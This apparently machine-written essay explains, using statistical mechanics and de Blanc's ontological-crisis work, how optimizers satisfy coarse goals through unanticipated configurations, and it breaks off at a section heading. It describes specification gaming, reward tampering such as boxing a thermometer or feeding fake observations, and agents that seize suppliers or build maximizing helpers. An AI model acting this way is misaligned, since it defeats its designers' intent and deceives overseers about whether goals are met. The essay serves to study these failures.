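# How optimizers satisfy macroscopic goals through microscopic configurations nobody anticipated

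## Goals stated over macrostates and the configurations that realize them

A macroscopic goal describes a desired outcome in coarse terms, without specifying the fine detail. For example, "Hold this room at an average of 20 °C" specifies the air's average temperature but not the position or speed of each molecule. A room at 20 °C throughout meets this goal, but so does a room in which half the air is at 0 °C and half is at 40 °C. With the same amount of air, both rooms hold the same thermal energy, because the thermal energy of a thin gas is proportional to its absolute temperature. Whoever set the goal would not accept the second room, where one side is at the freezing point of water and the other is hotter than a human body.

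A process that searches for ways to meet the goal could still arrive at the split room, or at something stranger. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter from its molecules, already has most of the terms needed to describe this failure.

### The terms

A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at the finest level under discussion. For the air in a room, this is usually the position and momentum of every molecule, or six numbers per molecule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). A *macrostate* is a coarse description that many microstates share. In *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, Lebowitz (2021) divides a container into cells and specifies a macrostate by the number of particles, the momentum and the energy in each cell, within some tolerance. An average temperature of 20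 °C, give or take half a degree, is a much coarser macrostate.

The *coarse-graining map* φ assigns each microstate x to its macrostate φ(x). In the room, φ averages the energy of motion over all the molecules and converts the result to degrees. Every microstate has exactly one macrostate, so the average cannot change unless some molecule does. Different microstates can share a macrostate, however, because swapping two molecules does not change the average. A microstate that φ assigns to a given macrostate is a *realization* of it. *Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) treats "realizing" a macrostate and "coarse-graining to" it as equivalent.

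A system can be described at more than two levels. One map gives each cell a temperature based on its molecules, and a second averages the cell temperatures. At the middle level, "half at 0 °C, half at 40 °C" is still a coarse description, because a vast number of molecular arrangements fit it. If a discussion goes no lower than the cells, the pattern of cell temperatures serves as the microstate.

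Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the fact that one higher-level property can have many different lower-level bases. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967 using the example of pain, which mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel despite having quite different nervous systems. Jerry Fodor used it in 1974 to argue against reducing psychology or economics to physics. Temperature is another standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a solid, and that even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. This section needs only the fact that φ maps many states to one, whichever side is right about reduction.

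A *utility function* U assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, assumes that goals take this form, with U defined on the states of whatever model the agent has of its environment. One of his examples is keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. For the room, let U be 1 when the average temperature is within half a degree of 20 °C and 0 otherwise.

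This U has no term for molecules, but the combined function U∘φ assigns a value, U(φ(x)), to every microstate x. De Blanc uses the same composition to carry a goal from an old model of the world to a new one. A goal is *refinement-invariant* if this composition preserves its values at every further level of detail. The even room and the split room both get 1, and U can't rank one above the other because φ averages away the difference between them.

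The *ordinary distribution* gives the probability of each realization when nothing selects among them. For a gas sealed in a box, physicists usually take probability to be proportional to volume in the space of microstates. Lebowitz explicitly adopts this assumption in his article without trying to justify it. A real room has radiators, windows and people, so its ordinary distribution includes warm air under the ceiling and a cold patch by the door. A 40-degree difference between the two halves of the box or room is very rare under either distribution.

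An *optimizer* is a process that searches among options and selects those ranking high on some criterion. For example, a controller is an optimizer if it predicts the average temperature that each of ten thousand schedules for the heater, cooler and fans would produce, then runs the schedule with the best predicted temperature. The wiki entry *Optimization* describes such processes as searching a large space and hitting small targets that the ordinary distribution would rarely hit.

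### Why people state goals coarsely

People state goals over macrostates partly because nobody can write out all the acceptable microstates. One cubic centimetre of an ideal gas at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure contains 2.7×10^19 atoms, according to the University of Central Florida's physics textbook *Chapter 15 Thermodynamics*, and a room of 50 cubic metres holds more than 10^27 molecules. A person who read a single microstate of that room could not tell whether it was comfortable. De Blanc makes the related point that programmers need a model whose states they can comprehend in order to assign utilities to those states by hand.

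Stating a goal coarsely also normally does no harm, because under the ordinary distribution nearly all realizations of a macrostate behave alike. This effect is strong even in a small system. If 100 gas molecules are each equally likely to be in the left or right half of a box, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are on the left is 2^-100, or about 8×10^-31. The arithmetic is the same for tossing 100 coins, where the University of Central Florida textbook puts the chance of 45 to 55 heads at 73% and of 40 to 60 heads at 96%. Someone who tossed all the coins once a second would get 100 heads or 100 tails about once in 2×10^22 years, which is about a trillion times the age of the universe.

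Lebowitz notes that the macrostate with all N molecules in the left half of the container has a relative volume of order 2^-N. He calls a system macroscopic if it has at least about 10^20 particles. At that size, 2^-N written as a decimal has about 3×10^19 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

The split room yields to a similar calculation. Lebowitz gives the logarithm of a macrostate's volume, per molecule of a dilute gas in equilibrium, as

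(3/2) log T − log(N/V) + a constant,

where T is the absolute temperature and N/V the density. Apply this to each half of the room separately, with equal densities, one half at 273 K and the other at 313 K. The result per molecule is lower than for an even 293 K by about 0.0035. That looks negligible, but it counts once for every molecule, and it sits in an exponent. For a single cubic centimetre of gas divided in this way, the split macrostate is smaller than the even one by a factor of roughly e^(9×10^16).

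"20 °C" is a very good shorthand for the state of a room. A person who knows only the average temperature concludes that the pipes will not freeze and that a child can sleep there, and in practice is right. Lebowitz explains that the relevant properties of a large system depend on sums over the whole system, where each term involves only a few particles, and that these sums are nearly the same for almost every microstate in equilibrium.

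The argument has limits even within physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on statistical mechanics reports Lavis's objection that the combinatorial argument proves only that the equilibrium region is larger than any other single region, not that it fills most of the space. In some systems the non-equilibrium regions are larger in total. One therefore has to check whether nearly all realizations behave alike for each system and each choice of φ. The claim is secure for air in a box, but a goal about tidy rooms or satisfied customers has no obvious volume to compute, and the belief that its usual realizations resemble one another rests on experience.

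Configurations this rare can also be easy to produce deliberately. The probability of 2^-100 applies to molecules moving freely, but a piston can push all 100 of them into the left half in a moment. An insulating partition with a cooler on one side and a heater on the other could produce the split room in an afternoon. Inferring "the room is comfortable" from "the average is 20 °C" assumes that the room's configuration comes from the ordinary distribution, and an optimizer does not draw its solutions from that distribution.

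### When an exotic configuration is a failure

An *exotic realization* is a configuration that is very rare under the ordinary distribution and that the goal's authors did not consider. The split room is an example. It fully satisfies the goal as written, since φ maps it to exactly the macrostate specified in the goal, but the authors would reject it on seeing it. The failure in question requires all of these conditions. Let x be the split room, y the even room, and V the authors' own standard, including everything they never wrote down. Then U(φ(x)) = U(φ(y)), while V(x) is far below V(y).

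Nearby cases lack one of these features. If the heater breaks down and the room falls to 12 °C, the controller has missed its goal. A room at 18 °C by the window and 22 °C by the radiator is uneven, but the people who set the goal know that rooms are like that and don't object. An engineer might also discover an exotic but unobjectionable realization, such as a pattern of air circulation that holds the average with half the electricity and leaves everyone comfortable.

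The definition is close to one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the scoring differs. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who picks a criterion because the best option they can see does well on it, while an option they haven't seen scores higher and is much worse by their real standard. In his example, a machine that is supposed to make people smile instead converts all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiling faces, because that gives more smiles. In the room example, the bad option only has to tie with the good one. The related article *Edge instantiation* has a closer case, in which adding four buckets of water to a cauldron and flooding the whole workplace both count as filling the cauldron.

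AI researchers would call the split room a case of specification gaming, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines as an agent's exploiting a literal reward specification in a way that diverges from the designer's intent. The term also covers cases where the designer rewards the wrong quantity and no exotic configuration is involved. For example, a landlord who wants warmth but rewards the controller for hours of heater use will get a heater running with the windows open.

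Changing the goal to "every cubic metre of air within one degree of 20 °C" would exclude the split room, but it replaces φ with a finer map, and the new macrostate has exotic realizations of its own. Air at an even 20 °C with most of its oxygen collected at one end of the room would meet the amended goal. The people who wrote the goal did not think to require well-mixed air because air in rooms is always well mixed. The conditions most likely to be missing from a goal are those that have always held under the ordinary distribution, because nobody has had to ask for them.

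### Exotic realizations and deceived sensors

Tampering with a thermometer does not meet the goal, though it can look like the same trick. Suppose the controller encloses the room's only sensor in a small box and keeps the box at 20 °C. The room can then cool to 5 °C while the display still shows 20 °C. The goal is unmet because φ maps the state of the air to "5 °C", whatever the display shows.

| State of the room | True average | Reading | Goal met? | Would the authors accept it? |
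|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Half at 0 °C, half at 40 °C, accurate sensors throughout | 20 °C | 20 °C | Yes | No |
| Cold room, sensor in a warm box | 5 °C | 20 °C | No | No |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) covers the general form of the boxed sensor. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward. The paper describes an agent that tampers with the input to the function that computes this reward, so that the reward is based on inaccurate information about the underlying state. In one hypothetical example, an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected, and it feeds the function fake observations of diamonds.

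*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) similarly distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The split room is an example of gaming, since nothing has interfered with that process.

The two failures need different fixes. Adding thermometers, or sealing the existing one, would expose the boxed sensor but would not help with the split room, where a perfect measurement of the average would correctly read 20 °C. De Blanc's remedy has the same limit. He regards any reward signal as only a proxy for changes in the environment and would rather write those changes directly into the utility function. An agent built this way would have no reason to box the thermometer, because its utility would depend on the air itself, but a utility function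 over the average air temperature would still give the split room the maximum score.

Whether a case is an exotic realization of a goal or a failure to meet it depends on which state the goal refers to. If the engineer had written "keep the display at 20 °C", the boxed sensor would satisfy the goal as written and would be an exotic realization of that macrostate. Designers easily end up writing goals like this, because a machine has access only to its inputs. In the example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a person wants one apricot on a plate, but the agent receives a camera image and a signal from someone pressing a button. *Locality of goals* argues that a system whose goal concerns its own input may manipulate that input, while a system whose goal concerns the environment may destroy whatever the goal left unspecified. Classifying a case therefore means identifying what the goal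 refers to, then checking whether that condition holds. If the goal refers to the air, the condition fails in the room with the boxed sensor but holds in the room that is freezing at one end and sweltering at the other.

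## How a refinement-invariant goal is carried down to finer descriptions

The goal for the room depends on a theory of what air is made of, and physicists revise such theories. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent starts with classical physics and calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model. That model may contain no atoms, in which case the agent can predict what will happen but has no way to score it. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* here is its model of the environment, including the states and objects in that model.

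Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates two sources of such crises. The model's granularity may change, so that it describes the same environment in more or less detail, as when physicists replaced atomic theory with subatomic theory. Or the context may change while the level of detail stays the same, as when an agent meets a culture in which pointing a finger is a grave insult. Refinement invariance addresses only changes in granularity.

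### The diamond maximizer

Diamond looks like an easier target than comfort because it has a short definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and considers an agent whose task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It assumes the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes most other difficulties.

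AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predicted inputs. A good hypothesis may contain an atomically detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding which parts of that model represent diamonds.

The AIXI-atomic variant avoids this by restricting the hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, of the sort a physicist might have described in 1900. All of them share one format, in which carbon atoms are objects of type 6 and each atom has a list of its bonding partners. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent gives every simulated universe a prior probability, updates these probabilities on its sensory data, and takes the action with the highest expected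 amount of diamond.

Real carbon atoms have nuclei. Once the agent sees experimental results about nuclei and quanta, no universe on its list has the right physics, but one must still fit the evidence best. The simplest candidate is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. AIXI-atomic then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer, though it isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

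Arbital describes this agent as caring only about fundamental carbon and calls the metaphor exact. The algebra bears that out. Let F be the universes with fundamental carbon atoms and Q the universes of quarks. Imagine another agent that believes almost entirely in Q but has the same utility, c, for every universe in Q. Its expected utility for an action a is

P(F) · E[U | F, a] + P(Q) · c.

The agent's actions cannot change which kind of universe it lives in, so P(Q) · c is the same for every action. The agent's ranking of actions therefore depends only on F, however improbable F is. AIXI-atomic assigns Q zero probability and ranks the actions the same way.

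A chemist who learned nuclear physics would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep counting them. The Arbital article calls this step *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for it.

A commenter below the article objects that the difficulty comes only from the toy example, since nobody would write an atomic world-model by hand, and whatever process taught the agent a concept could find its referent again under new physics. This seems right as an objection to hand-coding, and Arbital reaches the same conclusion. But the agent must also use a learned concept to classify states that nobody had described when it learned the concept. Arbital expects the same trouble to arise well before any discovery in physics, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally.

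### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc gives a rebinding formula for a restricted class of models. The programmers defined the utility function U on an old ontology O_0, and the agent now considers a new ontology O_1 more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map from the new ontology to the old one, φ: O_1 → O_0. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the utility of the corresponding old state.

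His φ is stochastic, which means that it takes a new state to a probability distribution over old states. With n_0 old states and n_1 new ones, φ is a matrix with n_0 rows and n_1 columns, and each column sums to 1. The utility of new state j is an average over the old states:

(U∘φ)(j) = Σ_i φ_ij U(i).

Both ontologies are *finite state models*. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters one of finitely many hidden states, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix T^x gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Both models have the same available actions and readings, because these are fixed properties of the agent's body.

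Before constructing φ, De Blanc sets out the requirements it should meet. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they match state for state, φ should be that match. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. The last requirement matters most, since two models of the same reality ought to resemble each other without matching exactly.

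An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc adds a companion map from old to new. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and fits the two maps jointly. His standard is *bisimulation*, a computer science notion in which each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action on a new state, one translates the state into O_0 with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings.

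For closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖R), which is zero when the distribution R equals P and grows as R gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. He sums the divergences over the columns of each matrix. The quantity to minimize is

Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T_0^x φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φ T_1^x φ⁻¹) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0 φ) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1 φ⁻¹).

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in front of each of the two sensor products, so the matrices have incompatible sizes. The formula here follows his prose.

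He tried the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively it should still go to the right end, although de Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the cell one step short of it. A hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

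| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which matches intuition. Cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 each clearly correspond to one old cell, and the middle cell is split about evenly between old cells 2 and 3.

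The fit is worse in the middle than at the ends. When the agent steps right from new cell 2, it moves to new cell 3. The detour through the old model goes from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ then maps to new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and new cell 4 with probability 0.715. This column alone adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total. For a step from new cell 4 to new cell 5, the detour gives the same result as the direct step and adds nothing. Translating there and back returns the middle cell to itself with a probability of only 0.276, so De Blanc's remark that this nearly recovers the original state holds at the two ends but not in the middle.

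The looseness didn't matter here because this goal concerned only the end of the corridor. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the same φ would give 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, so the middle cell would get a value that no old cell had.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It is intractable for large ontologies, and he leaves open how to treat continuous models or an agent whose sensors change.

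### A chain of refinements

A *refinement* splits old states into several new ones, each of which falls wholly inside one old state. Every column of φ then holds a single 1, so φ is an ordinary function, the coarse-graining map. The five-cell corridor replaces the old model but doesn't refine it, because its middle cell straddles two old ones.

Physicists have refined their descriptions of matter more than once, so the translation has to work repeatedly. Call the level at which the authors first assign values the *anchor level*, O_0. Let O_1, O_2 and so on be successive refinements, with a map φ_k: O_k → O_(k−1) for each. The goal at level n is

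U_n = U∘φ_1∘φ_2∘…∘φ_n.

A goal is *refinement-invariant* if this formula gives its values at every level. Equivalently, U_n = U_(n−1)∘φ_n at each step, so a finer state has the same value as the coarser state it realizes.

U_n is therefore constant across all realizations of an anchor-level state. Let Φ_n be the combined map φ_1∘…∘φ_n. If x and y are level-n states that both realize the anchor state s, then Φ_n(x) = Φ_n(y) = s, and U_n(x) = U(s) = U_n(y). For the room, φ_1 maps cells to the average, φ_2 maps molecules to cells, and φ_3 maps nuclei and electrons to molecules. The even room and the split room remain tied at each of these levels.

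The number of tied states grows quickly with refinement. If two anchor states are worth 1 and 0, and each refinement splits every state into ten, then twelve refinements produce two trillion states, and a trillion of them share the top value.

This way of defining a goal suits someone who doubts that physics has a lowest level. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the more familiar approach, which makes utility a function of complete physical configurations of the universe. Under that approach, a utility function for beauty would have to identify beauty from the positions of quarks, or of whatever is most basic. Whoever writes the function needs to know what is most basic, and Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. If every level has another beneath it, there is no complete configuration for the function to evaluate.

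A refinement-invariant goal needs no such configuration. A state at level n is n steps from the anchor, and discovering level n+1 adds one more map without changing any earlier values. Even if the chain never ends, a world can be treated as a sequence x_0, x_1, x_2, … in which φ_n(x_n) = x_(n−1), and its utility is U(x_0). The same property gives full utility to an exotic realization of the goal at whatever level someone finds it, though whether this adds danger is a separate question.

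Two states with equal utility now can lead to different futures. If the 40 °C half of the split room is against a cold outside wall, the split room loses heat faster than the even room would, so its average temperature is lower an hour later. An agent that plans ahead would prefer the even room because of that later average, even though U is 1 for both rooms at the start.

*Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) proves that, under three conditions, the lowest expected cost an agent can achieve depends only on its coarse state, not on which realization of that state it occupies. For every time and every action, all realizations of a coarse state must have the same immediate cost and the same total probability of moving into each coarse state. They must also have the same cost at the final step. The proof works backwards from the final step: if the claim holds one step later, then every term in the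 current step's calculation depends only on the coarse state, and so does the minimum.

Refinement invariance guarantees the conditions on cost but not the one on transitions, which de Blanc's bisimulation terms approximate. The theorem requires the equalities to hold under every available action, including actions the agent has so far had no reason to take. An agent with a refinement-invariant goal can therefore prefer one realization to another, but only when the difference affects which macrostates come later.

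### Where the facts do not supply the map

All these formulas take φ as given. Physics supplies φ for the air in a room, but Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* finds a normative question even there. People respond to warmth as if it were a basic quality of things, while physics describes only moving particles. The article argues that people ought to transfer their attachment from warmth to the moving particles and not despair at the coldness of the universe. Few would disagree, but the case of carbon is harder.

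A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons finds that carbon-14 atoms have two more than ordinary carbon-12 atoms. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same kinds of chemical bond. The Alignment Forum's entry *diamond maximizer* stipulates that any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. It could equally have required exactly six neutrons as well, and no experiment would have shown that choice to be wrong.

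Under strict invariance, φ maps a carbon-14 atom to carbon, because a chemist with only atomic theory would have classed it that way. The atom therefore gets the same value as any other carbon atom. But keeping the old classification is also a decision. Carbon-14 is radioactive, so a jeweller who had ordered diamonds would probably want to be consulted before it was used to make them.

De Blanc's criterion does not remove the problem, because it fits φ to predictions and the quantity it minimizes does not include U. Two errors that are equally bad as predictions get the same penalty, even if only one of them matters to the people who set the goal.

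Arbital compares carbon-14 with the chimpanzee. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and then they learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Someone who knew all the facts, including that chimpanzees have a frontal cortex of a certain size, reason from means to ends, and feel empathy but lack recursive language, would still have to decide whether to care about them as one cares about people. Anyone who rewrites "person" in terms of cognitive parts makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. In this case the old description never clearly classified chimpanzees, so there is no earlier verdict for φ to preserve.

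People with different values can also respond differently to the same discovery. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist and a hedonic utilitarian who both accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist used to care about a single future self, which doesn't exist in the new ontology. On this account, a reasonable egoist starts to place some value on the experiences of people who are partially the same person. Another egoist might ignore everyone whose degree of identity falls below some threshold, and Parfit's argument doesn't settle which response is right.

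Arbital suggests separating a formal part of the problem from the judgement of edge cases. An agent might bind the goal at least to carbon-12, flag carbon-14 as doubtful, and ask the programmers about it. But "programmer" is also a term of the old ontology, and an agent that can no longer identify carbon atoms may be unable to identify programmers either.

### Averaging instead of strict invariance

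A goal can do without a lowest level and still value some realizations of a macrostate above others. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, from the 1960s, an agent attaches both probability and utility to propositions such as "the room averages 20 °C". The theory assumes that any proposition, however detailed, splits into more specific ones. As *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* emphasizes, an agent of this kind never has to evaluate a complete world. It only has to keep its valuations coherent when it splits a proposition into parts. If B_1 and B_2 are the two ways in which A can be true, then

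U(A) = P(B_1 | A) · U(A and B_1) + P(B_2 | A) · U(A and B_2).

Let A be "the room averages 20 °C", and suppose an evenly heated room is worth 1 and a room split between hot and cold is worth −10. If one in a million rooms that satisfy A is split, the expected value of A is 0.999989. Someone who assigns A a value of 1 is therefore right to four decimal places about rooms as they ordinarily occur, even if they strongly dislike split rooms. Under strict invariance, the split room is also assigned a value of 1.

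The difference also shows up in a milder case, when each cell of the original four-cell corridor, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, is cut into two equally probable halves. Strict invariance gives the half-cells utilities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Someone who wants to be as far right as possible would more naturally give them −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on. The averaging rule permits both, because each pair still averages to the old value.

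*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) bases its account of value refinement on the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they must either divide it or fight over it. On reflection, they see that "divide it" covers several arrangements. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than the division they first had in mind.

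In the formal model, an agent splits an act A into two finer acts without knowing beforehand what values u_1 and u_2 it will find for them. London and Mohseni require the present value of A to equal the expected average of its parts:

U_0(A) = E[q·u_1 + (1−q)·u_2],

where q is the probability of the first part given A. They call this the *refinement reflection principle*. It excludes an agent who expects A to look better, or worse, after closer thought and has not adjusted its value already. They also assume *refinement uncertainty*, a positive probability that u_1 and u_2 differ.

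These assumptions imply that refining the best available act, if doing so brings no loss, strictly raises the expected value of the agent's best option. Suppose that act, A, is worth 5 and has two versions, which are equally likely given A. The agent thinks that one is worth 7 and the other 3, but it does not yet know which is which. The average is 5 either way. Once the agent finds out, it can choose the version worth 7 instead of a mixture of the two. Further refinements add further gains as long as the same assumptions hold. If each refinement brings a fixed loss and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that loss.

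A refinement-invariant goal is the limiting case in which this gain is zero. It always assigns both parts of A the same utility as A itself, u_1 = u_2 = U_0(A), which trivially satisfies the reflection principle but violates refinement uncertainty. An agent with such a goal can still benefit from studying the world, since it may find more efficient or more reliable ways to reach the macrostate, but it has nothing to learn about which realizations it should want.

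The averaging rule constrains the finer values but does not determine them. If A is worth 0 and its halves are equally probable, the halves may be worth 1 and −1, 100 and −100, or 0 and 0. London and Mohseni have in mind an agent that spells out commitments it already endorses, as the arborist does on remembering the seeds. A machine whose only commitment is a number attached to an average temperature has no further commitments from which to derive the finer values. A review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* similarly objects that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution to the ontology problem. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability.

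## How an optimizer chooses among configurations its goal treats as equal

The even room and the split room satisfy the goal "an average of 20 °C" equally well. A controller that broke the tie by drawing a realization at random from the ordinary distribution would almost always get a normal room, because nearly all realizations are normal. The goal also gives a controller no reason to prefer the split room, so it seems unlikely that a controller would build one.

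Few optimizers break ties at random. A controller usually ranks plans by some criterion c in addition to its goal U, such as the electricity bill. Among the plans that do best on U, it picks the one that does best on c, so c alone determines which of the tied configurations it produces. A programmer may have specified c deliberately, or c may be a by-product of how the search works.

### What breaks the tie

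Cost is the most familiar tie-breaker. Take a winter night with 0 °C outdoors. One half of the room is mostly window and loses 100 watts for every degree above the outdoor temperature, while the other half is well insulated and loses 20 watts per degree. The controller can draw an insulating curtain between them. With the halves at T_1 and T_2, the heaters must supply 100·T_1 + 20·T_2 watts. The goal requires only that the two temperatures average 20, so T_2 = 40 − T_1, and the heating power is

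800 + 80·T_1.

Each degree the window half drops saves 80 watts, so the plan that uses the least power lets that half fall as far as it can, to 0 °C, and keeps the other half at 40 °C. This split room needs 800 watts, while the even room needs 2,400.

A much smaller difference would have the same effect. If the window half lost 20.2 watts per degree, the even room would need 804 watts and the split room 800. The controller would still split the room, provided the curtain used less power than the 4 watts it saved.

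Speed can also determine which configuration the optimizer chooses. Suppose a cold room has a large heater at one end and a small one at the other. Running both at full power raises the average temperature fastest, but it overheats one end. To keep the ends equal, the controller would have to run the large heater below full power and reach 20 °C later.

When the goal is to maximize a count, an optimizer chooses unusual configurations because they let it make more items. A builder who wants as many rooms at 20 °C as possible from a fixed stock of materials does best with rooms the size of a matchbox. Each tiny room counts as one room at 20 °C, just as a full-sized room does, so a thousand tiny rooms score higher than one large one. The molecular smiling faces in Yudkowsky's example are small for the same reason.

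Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed such a goal at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data over time, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher on this goal by building devices that encrypt highly regular streams of ones and zeros and then give it the keys. Each key turns apparent noise into a simple pattern, which is a large gain in compression.

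Two broader terms cover such outcomes. Nick Bostrom's *perverse instantiation* is any way of meeting a goal's stated criterion that violates the intentions behind it. Yudkowsky's *unforeseen maximum* is the narrower case in which the overlooked option scores strictly higher than those the designers considered. Yudkowsky suggests that designers miss these options because people automatically think of solutions they would like, for example when looking for ways to produce smiles.

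### Why unmentioned variables go to extremes

Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the room example, the objective depends on the average, and the difference between the halves is unconstrained.

Optimization pushes a variable the objective omits to an extreme only if something connects that variable to the ranking, usually a shared resource. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes this connection precise. In the theorem, a state of the world is a list of n features, each with a lower bound. A cost function limits which states are feasible, and increasing any feature raises the cost. The stated goal depends on fewer than n features and rises with each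 of them. If a sequence of feasible states converges to one where the stated goal is at its maximum, every feature the goal omits is at its lower bound there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a feature not included in the goal were above its lower bound at the maximum. The optimizer could reduce that feature and use the freed resources for one that is included. This would raise the goal's value, so the state was not the maximum.

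In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, both at least 0, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. An optimizer that maximizes x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, because any increase in beauty lowers the maximum feasible happiness.

This proof relies on U continuing to rise. Under the goal "an average of 20 °C", U stops rising once the controller meets the goal, and spare resources then add nothing to it. A similar argument works if the controller prefers plans that use fewer resources. Suppose the mentioned features are held at values that meet the goal. If an unmentioned feature uses resources and is above its lower bound, reducing it saves resources and leaves U unchanged, so the plan that uses the fewest resources has that feature at its lower bound.

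Arbital calls this tendency *edge instantiation*. Its article of that name argues that for most goals people try to write down, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space and looks like a weird extreme to the people who wrote the goal. The article separates this from ambiguity. "Smile" covers many objects, and one chosen at random might surprise the person who asked. An optimizer makes a different kind of error because it consistently picks the highest-scoring object, and extreme objects tend to score highest.

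### Why a goal with only two values does not escape

An obvious remedy is to remove the incentive to go further. Let U be 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that flooding the workplace earns nothing extra. But an agent chooses plans whose results are uncertain, and for a goal with only these two values, the expected utility of a plan is its probability of success:

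E[U | π] = P(success | π).

In Arbital's example, pouring four buckets into a cauldron and stopping succeeds with probability 0.999. The agent could instead build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks down or someone removes some water, which raises the probability to 0.9999. The utility function has no penalty to offset this gain of 0.0009, so the plan with helpers scores higher, although the function values the two final states equally.

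*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* reaches a similar result with a target value. Its starting point is a doubt about Russell's remark: if the goal is to produce 15 widgets, and 15 is an ordinary number of widgets, the agent may have no need to push anything to an extreme. Let the utility be −(v − 15)^2, where v is the number produced. Its expected value under a plan is

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)^2.

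An ordinary plan that produces 15 widgets on average makes the second term zero, but the first term remains. If the output has a standard deviation of 2, the plan scores −4. A plan with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −0.01, and the agent might achieve this by building spare factories and taking control of its suppliers.

One could also have the agent *satisfice*, meaning that it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Both the four buckets and the flood meet this threshold, so the choice depends on which plan the agent's search proposes first. Arbital gives the example of a planning routine that tries to minimize its own use of disk space. If the instruction "keep pouring" takes less space than "pour four buckets, check the level and stop", the agent considers the flood first and accepts it without looking further. The agent might also find that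 the easiest way to reach 0.999 is to build another agent that maximizes expected utility.

### How much selection an exotic realization needs

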